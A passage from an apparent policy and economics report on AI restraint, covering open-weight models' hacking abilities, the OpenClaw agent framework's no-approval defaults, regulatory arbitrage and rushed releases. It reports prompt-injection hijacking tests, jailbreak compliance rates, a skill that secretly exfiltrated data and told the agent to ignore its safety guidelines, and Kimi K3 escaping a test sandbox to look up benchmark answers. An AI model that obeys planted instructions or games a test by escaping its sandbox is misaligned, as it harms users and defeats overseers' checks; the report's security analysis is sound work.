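These lags are measured against publicly available models, so they understate how long a developer can keep an ability scarce by not releasing it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, and three months later this was still keeping some ability to exploit software flaws out of circulation. In July CAISI published scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, and GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at its release in June, scored 21.4%.

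A model well behind the leaders can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM 5.3, a later model in the same series, built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

Most of the leading developers are Chinese. Besides Moonshot and DeepSeek, they include the e-commerce company Alibaba and Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, but by July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion, so its owners have a lot to lose even if anyone it harmed could collect little.

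### Hijacked agents and malicious requests

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An agent asked to summarise a mailbox might find a message with instructions to forward the user's passwords. The danger grows with autonomy, because a more autonomous agent needs approval less often, which gives the user fewer chances to notice the attack.

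CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on computers it controlled rather than through the company's own service. The results therefore reflect what someone who downloads the models would get. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for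 the American models.

The Commerce Secretary presented these findings as proof of American dominance, and CAISI had instructions to compare American AI with that of adversaries. Neither fact makes the findings wrong, but CAISI's later tests had more mixed results.

For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI put models in a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to make them carry out four malicious tasks. For each model, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of task and hiding place, then tried it on new cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that kept inventing attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but not as long as the closed American models. So an open-weight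 developer can make its agents much harder to hijack, and DeepSeek's 2025 results don't hold for all open-weight developers.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 questions that had a plainly harmful purpose, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on 10 tasks that involved building attacks on Chrome's engine, for which CAISI stated no malicious purpose.

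Moonshot's models have had less testing of this sort. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 covered its abilities, censorship and popularity. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. One test used a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5 with some of their safeguards switched off for the test. K3 completed the attack in one of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders, and K3 started with access to it, so this result applies to small, poorly protected companies.

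### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot partly addressed this in its next model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. The company had noticed that its model got steadily better at hacking during training, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The skill came partly from security material in the general training data and partly from security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

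It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The released K3.1 Pro fails twice as often as the uncut version, but it is still very good at hacking. K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement. They may also do little for public safety, because an attacker can use DeepSeek's rival V4.1-Flash or train K3.1 Pro on the missing material. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's own count.

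Moonshot explained that it did not want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A developer that follows this rule behaves like the trailing firm in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. If the closed developers paused, Moonshot would eventually have to pause too under its rule. But the rule covers only hacking, and Moonshot can drop it at any time.

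The company may also have had legal reasons. A week earlier, China had proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). K3 had also drawn criticism in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Still, Moonshot showed restraint by releasing a weaker product than the one it had already built. It also published a comparison that let outsiders see how little the cuts achieved.

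Alibaba held back more completely in mid-November, when it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba can therefore monitor the model's users and withdraw the model. It can also charge for access without competing against other hosts, so the decision may have cost it nothing. If Alibaba kept the weights closed simply because that was more profitable, it wasn't exercising restraint, though the effect on safety is much the same.

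### Mavericks on price, openness or autonomy

Baker's tests for a maverick give different answers for price, openness and autonomy.

Developers of open-weight models compete less aggressively on price than their reputation suggests. Moonshot charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, but the same as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. According to the newsletter Interconnects, an open model brings huge savings once it can do a given task, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Open-weight developers are therefore mavericks on the price of routine work, but they have much less influence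 over what the incumbents charge for their newest abilities.

Developers of open-weight models differ most clearly from the leading closed developers in publishing their weights. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a commercial reason to keep their best weights private, since they sell access to those models, so an open release may not disrupt any coordination among them. Publishing weights also doesn't guarantee much influence. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had at the same age.

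The case that open-weight developers break industry restraint is weakest on autonomy. Moonshot's agent tied for last in the AI Agent Index, but that ranking reflects disclosure rather than autonomy. None of the evidence here shows an open-weight developer removing an approval step and its rivals following. American limits on chip sales to China could serve as the outside shock that one of Baker's tests requires, because they restrict Chinese developers but not American ones. If Chinese developers are preventing restraint, tighter limits should make the incumbents more cautious.

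Anthropic's behaviour gives a little evidence against that. It announced a six-week delay in training 26 days after the weights of K3.1 Pro came out, so a strong open-weight rival about three months behind did not stop it from slowing down. Such a rival might well prevent a longer delay, since Amodei would accept one only if competitors had to wait too.

Success may also do little to make an open-weight developer more cautious, because other companies can host its model and earn much of the revenue. A developer that wants that revenue may stop publishing its best weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. As long as it publishes them, it affects autonomy mainly by supplying capable models to people who want agents with fewer restrictions than the incumbents impose.

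## Hobbyists and open-source agent frameworks

An agent framework costs almost nothing to build compared with a model. A programmer can write one at home, connect it to a model that a large developer has trained, and give the framework away.

### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal and let it plan its own steps, search the web and write files. AutoGPT normally asked the user to approve each step, though a continuous mode let it run without approval. It soon became one of the most popular projects on GitHub, but it often got stuck repeating itself, so running it unsupervised was of little use.

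Models had improved a great deal by 2025, when Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began building a tool that worked through WhatsApp. *OpenClaw creator’s advice to AI builders is to be more playful* reports that he put it aside because he assumed the AI labs would soon release something similar. He went ahead in November. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the prototype took an hour and that he made it because he "was annoyed that it didn't exist".

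After several name changes, the project became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By mid-February, less than three months after the first version, some 600 people had contributed to the code and 196,000 had starred it on GitHub, a pace Willison (2026) called "wild". In May the star count passed 330,000, according to Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*. A star is only a bookmark, and nobody seems to know how many copies are running. VentureBeat's *OpenClaw 500000 instances no enterprise kill switch* puts the number at half a million, while eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* gives more than 2.2 million.

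### An assistant that doesn't ask

OpenClaw runs continuously on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It remembers earlier conversations, controls a web browser, reads and writes files, runs commands and carries out scheduled jobs. Users can extend it with skills, which are folders of instructions and code that other people have written. Users often download these from ClawHub, a public store.

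OpenClaw relied on the labs' models. It sends its requests to whichever model the user picks, including Claude and GPT, so it had no better model than the incumbents' own products did. It differed in how much it let the model do. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent asked before sensitive steps, and Claude Code showed approval prompts unless programmers turned them off.

According to *The trust boundary*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the software by default runs commands directly on the user's machine without asking first, and the sandbox is off unless the user sets it up. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* still gave the same default in late November 2026 and called running without approvals "YOLO mode". Users can switch to the "cautious" preset, which makes the agent ask before running any command that isn't on an approved list.

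The maintainers defend this default as a deliberate design choice, "not a vulnerability by itself". They argue in OpenClaw's security guidance that the software is a personal assistant for one trusted person on their own machine. They also describe the defaults as conservative. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the control program in a normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of obeying the message.

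OpenClaw restricts who may give the agent orders but places few limits on what the agent may then do. This leaves the agent open to hijacking, because it also reads emails and web pages written by strangers. The design would be reasonable if the agent read only its orders.

The first versions of OpenClaw required some technical skill to use safely. One of its maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for people who couldn't use a command line. UNU's *The lobster in the machine* is therefore too generous in crediting OpenClaw with bringing agents to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message, though earlier frameworks did require users to write code.

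Steinberger's success is some evidence that the incumbents had been holding back. He made a popular assistant out of their models in an hour, so technical difficulty can't have been the main obstacle. But this doesn't prove restraint, because OpenAI might have expected an assistant with these permissions to cost it more in lawsuits and lost business customers than it earned. Steinberger could release one because he wasn't selling it and had no business customers to lose.

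### Who answers for an accident

Steinberger wasn't judgment-proof in the ordinary sense of having too little money to pay damages. Roytburg mentions a reported €100 million sale of his previous company. But he published OpenClaw under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use and modify the code and disclaims liability for damage. A stranger whose data leaked never accepted that licence and could still try to sue. They would have to show that Steinberger was to blame, rather than the user who installed the agent, the author of a faulty skill, the company that trained the model or the criminal who sent the malicious email, and each of them could plausibly blame another.

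Users can accept risks only for themselves, but someone who connects OpenClaw to a mailbox also exposes everyone who has written to it. In one Reddit post, a user who had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram complained that it started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The recipients had not agreed to take that risk. Employees may also install such an agent at work without telling anyone, which puts their employer's data at risk.

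Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost its user $2,000 and other people $10,000. Requiring the user to approve its riskier actions would cut the chance to 0.2% but take $50 worth of the user's time. The user would save only $16 in expected losses, less than the value of that time, even though everyone together would save $96. If 500,000 users skip the approvals for this reason, the result is 4,000 extra accidents a year. The law could in principle make users pay for harm to others, but a victim would first have to find out whose agent caused it.

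No single party decides how much autonomy an agent has. The model's developer decides what the model refuses to do, the maintainers choose the default permissions, skill authors add abilities, and each user decides which accounts to connect. The maintainers probably have more influence than this division suggests, because many people never change a default. OpenClaw's maintainers left approvals off, so most of its users may be running agents that act without approval.

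### The trouble with skills

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls agents of this kind insecure by default because they read untrusted material, keep working without waiting for a person, accept extensions from outsiders, and have access to private files and accounts. Each property is manageable alone, but together they allow a malicious email or skill to use everything the owner has given the agent.

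The best-known statistic about this danger comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). *Agent Skills in the Wild* found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 skills, which weren't specific to OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues, in a survey of earlier research, attribute the figure to Cisco, the network equipment company, but Chang, Narajala and Habler were citing other people's research in Cisco's post about OpenClaw.

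In December 2025 Liu and colleagues downloaded 42,447 skills from two general marketplaces, neither of which was ClawHub. They removed duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and skills whose source had been deleted, leaving 31,132. Their software searched the code for suspicious patterns, used a language model to examine the instructions, and flagged 26.1% of the skills. The most common problems were ways for private data to leave the computer (13.3%) and requests for more power than the skill's purpose required (11.8%).

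According to the researchers' manual labels, 86.7% of the skills the software flagged had a problem, and it caught 82.5% of the skills that did. If these rates hold for the whole collection, about 27% of the skills have a problem, which is close to the share the software flagged because its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out.

A larger problem is that the study defines vulnerability broadly. Its definition covers deliberate theft, careless programming and practices that only might lead to harm, such as not specifying the exact version of another program that a skill relies on. It counted 67.4% of security-testing tools as vulnerable, partly because their legitimate work looks like an attack. Only 5.2% of all skills, or about 1,600, had patterns serious enough to strongly suggest malice. But the deleted skills that the study left out may have been worse than average, since marketplaces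 and users tend to remove malicious skills once they discover them.

The incumbents share this problem, since Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all support the skill format, which Anthropic introduced. Liu and colleagues point out that users tend to approve a whole skill without reading it, and may then get no further prompts about what it does. An approval step protects people only if it comes before the dangerous action and they understand what they are approving.

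Evidence about OpenClaw's skills is less solid. ClawSecure, a security company with a commercial interest in the result, told eSecurity Planet that it had audited more than 2,890 of the most popular skills and found substantive vulnerabilities in over 41%. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a study that ran three scanners on 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, over 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% were flagged by all three. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners look for different kinds of threat, but it means that the percentage of skills any such study reports as dangerous depends heavily on the scanner.

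Cisco's own experiment was much smaller. Chang and colleagues ran a single skill, called "What Would Elon Do?", which secretly sent data to a server controlled by its author and told the agent to ignore its safety guidelines. OpenClaw carried out the instructions. Someone had artificially pushed the skill to first place in the store's rankings, so a high ranking didn't mean a skill was safe. Cisco sells security products for AI, and a test of one skill can't show how common such attacks are, but it did show that one could work.

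### What users and developers reported

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, October 2026) is the broadest study of reported problems. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums about OpenClaw, written between January and July. Two language models searched for posts about security, and the researchers kept the 1,218 that both selected. Human readers found that 162 of these described a concrete concern. The researchers also checked 358 issues labelled as security problems on OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept 180.

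They matched the reports to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and counted 521 instances of 59 types. About 35% involved access, such as control panels open to outsiders or agents that exceeded their permissions. Another 18% involved exposed private information, and 17% involved untrusted input that could steer the agent or get past its checks. Some of the reported problems didn't require an attacker. One user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about 2 million tokens (the units of text that model suppliers charge for) in six hours.

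These are counts of reports, and the researchers didn't confirm that each weakness was exploitable. The study is better evidence of the kinds of problems users have than of their frequency, because many accidents are never posted on Reddit and one frightening story can lead to several posts. The figure of 162 out of 25,000 therefore doesn't mean that fewer than 1% of users had a problem.

Controlled tests give better evidence of how well OpenClaw resists attacks. Zheng and colleagues cite one by Shan and colleagues in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. In another test they cite, the agent behaved safely 58.9% of the time overall but never when the user's intention was ambiguous. The result for ambiguous requests is directly relevant to approval steps, because an agent told to "organise" old emails may decide to delete them, and asking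 the user first would prevent the loss.

Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 safety suggestions from users' comments on the Reddit posts. Some 27% were about limiting what the agent could reach, 17% about isolating it from the rest of the computer, and only 10% about having a person approve its actions. These users seem to prefer narrow permissions to frequent questions. Narrow permissions are also a form of restraint, and they may work better than an approval prompt that people click without reading. But they require skill and effort, and Akhond and colleagues argue that such protections should be built in rather than left to users.

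### The case for OpenClaw

OpenClaw gave users control that the incumbents' products didn't. Users could choose the model, inspect and change the code, and keep the agent's memory in plain text files on their own computers. Supporters sometimes exaggerate this control. Neurohive's *OpenClaw the lobster that took over the world* asserts that the software sends no data to external servers, which can be true only if the model also runs on the user's machine. A user who picks Claude or GPT sends Anthropic or OpenAI whatever the agent passes to the model, possibly including private emails.

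Openness also helped outsiders find flaws. Anyone could read the code, and researchers produced several studies of OpenClaw within a year, whereas the AI Agent Index found little public information about the safety of most agents. Of the 180 GitHub issues that Akhond and colleagues kept for their study, 137 were closed when they collected them. Some may have been closed without a repair, because OpenClaw's maintainers usually take no action on reports of behavior they consider consistent with its design, including hidden instructions that steer the agent without getting past another safeguard. Attackers can also read the code, and a published repair protects only the users who install it.

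The best defence of OpenClaw is that a framework does little without a capable model. AutoGPT worked in much the same way in 2023 but was mostly a curiosity. The difference was better models, which the labs had chosen to sell to anyone with an account. On this view, the dangerous part was the incumbents' models, which Steinberger only connected.

The incumbents could also restrain OpenClaw by changing the terms on which its users get their models, as Anthropic did with its Claude subscriptions. But users can switch to open-weight models, which could make their agents less safe because these models are often easier to hijack. For any agent that can use tools, OpenClaw's own guidance recommends modern models trained to resist hijacking.

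### Whether a crowd can be a maverick

Merger law applies the term maverick to firms, and OpenClaw's users aren't a firm. They don't study Google's releases or decide together how much autonomy to allow. Users who run an agent for their own convenience also earn no profit from it, so an incumbent can't win them over by sharing its profits, as it can with the entrant in Kwoka and colleagues' model.

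Hobbyists could still have a maverick's effect. People who shared music files online had no common strategy, yet record companies had to respond to them. If enough people get used to an assistant that acts without asking and want the same from Google, Google will face the same pressure, even if nobody planned it. The current merger guidelines would allow for this, since they define a maverick by its effect rather than its intention.

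The project is a better candidate than the crowd, because its maintainers choose the default permissions and have motives that an outsider can identify. Steinberger wanted to have fun and inspire people rather than make a profit. He was losing up to $10,000 a month on OpenClaw, and when he announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, he wrote on steipete.me that turning OpenClaw into a huge company didn't excite him. Someone with those aims gains from a daring release as soon as it becomes popular, and loses much less than a company would if it later goes wrong.

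His announcement also said that an agent his mother could use would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". OpenClaw moved to a foundation, with OpenAI's support. Approvals were still off by default nine months later, although the project offered other safeguards, including a command that checks an installation for risky settings. This suggests that growth alone does not make mavericks cautious. It fits the idea that caution comes from having revenue and business customers to lose, since OpenClaw had gained users but little revenue and few business customers. However, this is only one case, and the maintainers may simply believe that their default is right.

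If an incumbent persuaded OpenClaw's developers to turn approvals on by default, most new users would start with approvals on, but anyone could still switch them off or publish a copy of OpenClaw without them. Li and colleagues also list 30 similar projects that users could install instead. Some are stricter than OpenClaw, such as NanoClaw, which runs its agent inside a sealed container.

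## Developers and deployments in lenient jurisdictions

A company that wants to give its agents more autonomy than one jurisdiction allows can look for a jurisdiction that allows more, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. How well this works depends on what the company moves there.

### Company, machines and customers

A developer chooses where to incorporate, where to run its systems and which countries' customers to serve.

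| What the developer moves | What it can escape | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Duties that its old home country places on local companies | Product rules wherever it still sells |
| The machines | Local rules on testing and operation | Product rules wherever it still sells |
| The customers | Product rules in the market it leaves | Rules where the company and its machines are |

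Whether the European Union's AI Act applies to a company depends mostly on where its customers are. *Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If a startup moved its headquarters from Berlin to Dubai and its servers to Texas but kept selling to Germans, the Act would still apply.

The Act also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, explains that lawmakers included this rule partly to stop organisations from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results. The rule could reach much further, and might cover a system's provider if someone in Europe shares an AI-generated picture from India on social media.

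Rules based on where customers are still have gaps. A developer with no staff or money in Europe can ignore a European fine, much as a judgment-proof startup can ignore a lawsuit. Europeans can download an open-weight model or a free agent framework from a site run elsewhere. If a developer in another country trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research there, the rules don't apply, because it has no European customers. The EU therefore has more control over the permissions of a product that Europeans buy than over a foreign training run.

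### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began testing 16 self-driving cars in San Francisco, with people in the front seats to supervise. California required a permit, which 20 other companies already had. Uber argued that it didn't need one because its cars couldn't drive themselves continuously, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Fleet to Arizona* (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration* (2016) reports that California revoked the cars' registrations and Uber sent them to Arizona, which required no permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads", according to Automotive Fleet.

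Uber kept its headquarters in San Francisco. It had to move only the cars, because the testing rules applied to wherever the cars drove.

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only lessen the impact, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was streaming a television show on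 her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, cut the crew from two people to one, and rarely checked whether its operators followed the rules. The agency also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

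The human supervisor mattered legally as well as practically. In California, Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because its cars couldn't drive without a human supervising them. In Arizona, an order issued 17 days before the crash required a written safety statement only from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Neither the argument nor the order depended on whether the supervisor was paying attention. A law that exempts AI agents whose actions require a user's approval would have the same weakness if users approve actions without reading them.

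Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Korosec (2018), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*, considered this notable because Ducey had used light regulation to attract technology companies. The suspension applied only to Uber. Arizona later founded an institute to research automated vehicles and advise on policy, but the state hadn't changed its testing requirements when the NTSB reported in November 2019, so other developers could still test as Uber had.

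In May 2018 Uber permanently ended its Arizona tests and planned to resume testing in Pittsburgh, according to Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018). It returned to public roads that December with two people in each car and a camera that set off a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Its cars drove at no more than 25 miles an hour in Pennsylvania, whereas the car in Tempe had been travelling at up to 45. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. A delay of some months might therefore have saved Herzberg, though the crash prompted many of the improvements.

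Uber escaped some outside checks by leaving California, but it is less clear that staying would have saved her. A California permit required specialised training, earlier tests under controlled conditions, and an operator who actively monitored the car. It didn't require a second operator, and an operator could have watched television there too. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive studies had examined how well state rules like California's worked.

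The industry stayed in California after Uber left. By January 2019 the state had approved 62 permits for tests with an operator on board. Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary, but all six developers testing there had one. State officials thought developers wanted a permit as a stamp of approval. Uber could avoid California's restrictions by leaving, but its departure didn't make them unsustainable for other developers.

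### What the EU requires, and when

European law gives AI developers less reason to move than its reputation suggests, because some of its most demanding rules don't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The Council announced the change on June 29, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable.

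| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| August 2, 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of those already in force |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and a transparency duty for some older systems that generate content |
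| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards that companies could use to show compliance. The delay gives a Berlin startup that sells a hiring agent 16 more months to comply, without having to relocate.

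The Act also has a limited effect on autonomy. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. A personal assistant that books flights without asking doesn't become high-risk just because it acts alone, although its underlying model may fall under the rules for general-purpose models.

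### Agents that reached Europe late

Several companies have nevertheless kept their most autonomous consumer products out of Europe, at least for a while. OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that work continuously in the background, in September 2026. It excluded individual subscribers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Britain and Switzerland until December 2 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude Duet had not reached European consumers by then (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*).

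Google's Gemini Spark can use a person's saved passwords and logged-in accounts to run errands on the web, though a person must approve payments. Google expanded it to more than 160 countries in July but left out the same European countries without giving a reason, according to *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026).

These delays are only weak evidence that safety rules hold agents back. OpenAI attributed its gradual release to the cost of computing. It also let European customers on its Business Premium plan use Dots from the start, so European law can't have ruled out the product altogether. Some of the delays affected Britain and Switzerland, which aren't in the EU, and Google also excluded Nigeria. Apple did blame European law for keeping its new Siri out of the EU, but it was objecting to a competition rule that would give rival assistants the same access to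 its devices. A company could face that rule however cautious its assistant was.

The launches show how easily a developer can offer different products in different countries. Even after Dots reached Europe, their payment feature was still available only in the United States.

### Singapore's advice and China's mixed signals

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework deals with autonomy more directly than the AI Act. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, to decide which actions need a person's approval, to test and monitor the agent, and to tell users what it can do. The framework is voluntary, so a developer in Singapore can disregard it without penalty, though a bank considering the agent might ask whether the agent complies.

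Zheng and colleagues recount that China's national computer emergency response centre issued an alert about serious security risks in OpenClaw. Local officials were more enthusiastic. Shenzhen's Longgang district, for example, proposed subsidies for people building businesses with the software. Chinese companies also produced their own versions, including Moonshot's KimiClaw. Zheng and colleagues cite a test of OpenClaw and five such versions that found significant vulnerabilities in all six.

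Longgang's position resembles Arizona's. A local government that attracts a new industry gets much of the investment and many of the jobs, while a national security agency is more likely to be blamed for an attack. Agents worsen this conflict between local and national interests because their victims can be anywhere. Arizona's lenient rules mainly endangered people on Arizona's roads, but a hijacked agent in Longgang could break into a company in Munich. Local officials have little reason to consider that harm when they decide what to allow.

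Australia's cyber security agency also led joint guidance with authorities in other countries that, according to Zheng and colleagues, classified autonomous agent frameworks as critical routes for attacks in 2026. Such guidance can influence what a company lets its employees install, but it does much less to restrain a hobbyist or startup in any country that wants to ignore it.

### Whether firms go where rules are weak

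Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. The pollution-haven hypothesis holds that strict environmental rules push dirty industries into countries with weaker rules. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986, and found that net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. So regulation shifted some production abroad, though imports can rise without any factory moving.

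Differences in environmental regulation usually have only a small effect on where firms locate. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) concluded in their research review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, that transport costs, nearby customers and skilled workers matter much more. But the average can understate the effect on the firms most likely to leave. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) found that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs also tended to be the hardest to move, and that regulation had a larger effect on polluting industries that could move easily.

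By this reasoning, AI incumbents should mostly stay where they are, since they depend on large data centres and on researchers who may not want to leave San Francisco or London. A startup with ten employees and rented computers can move much more easily. It may also gain more from moving, relative to its size, if compliance costs about the same for a small company as for a large one.

Strict rules in a large market can also affect what companies do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules can spread when companies apply them worldwide. Companies do this only if they want European customers enough to comply and find it cheaper or easier to make one product for everyone than a separate European version.

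That second condition probably holds for some forms of AI restraint but not others. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a European duty to test models for dangerous abilities could also affect what Americans get. But a developer can turn an approval step on in France and off in Texas at almost no cost. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be weakest for product permissions.

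Clear cases of AI developers relocating to escape safety rules are hard to find. Manus moved from China to Singapore, but apparently more for access to American money and technology than to avoid such rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to go. The lack of clear cases is only modest evidence that relocation is rare, because a company can give other reasons for moving, and a founder who dislikes one country's rules can start the company in another.

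## Incumbents speed up their own releases

An incumbent that sees a bolder rival winning customers can release its own product sooner or test it less. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts something like this, but the response is hard to observe because large AI developers release new products so often that some launch will follow almost any rival's.

### How to recognise a rushed release

The best evidence that a rival sped up an incumbent's release is a launch earlier than the date the incumbent had set before the rival appeared. If Google plans a launch for June, a startup releases a surprise product in March and Google launches in April, the startup probably brought the launch forward. Comparing the tests the incumbent planned with those it ran shows whether it also cut testing. The launch date doesn't show this, since a company can launch early because it finished early, or launch on time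 after dropping half its tests.

Comparing dates can also miss a rival's effect. AI launches often slip, and an incumbent under pressure may refuse a delay it would otherwise have accepted. It then launches on schedule, so the rival seems to have made no difference.

ChatGPT almost certainly led Google to release a chatbot sooner, but outsiders can't tell how much sooner because Google hadn't published a launch date beforehand. Google announced its conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but for the next 18 months it let outsiders try the model only in small, restricted trials. OpenAI, then the entrant, released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to people in the United States and Britain on March 21. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, which suggests haste.

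### The DeepSeek shock, day by day

The record is better for January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem before answering. Goldman (2025), in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, reported that R1 rivalled leading models such as OpenAI's o1, that DeepSeek claimed to have developed it at far lower cost, and that the company was giving it away.

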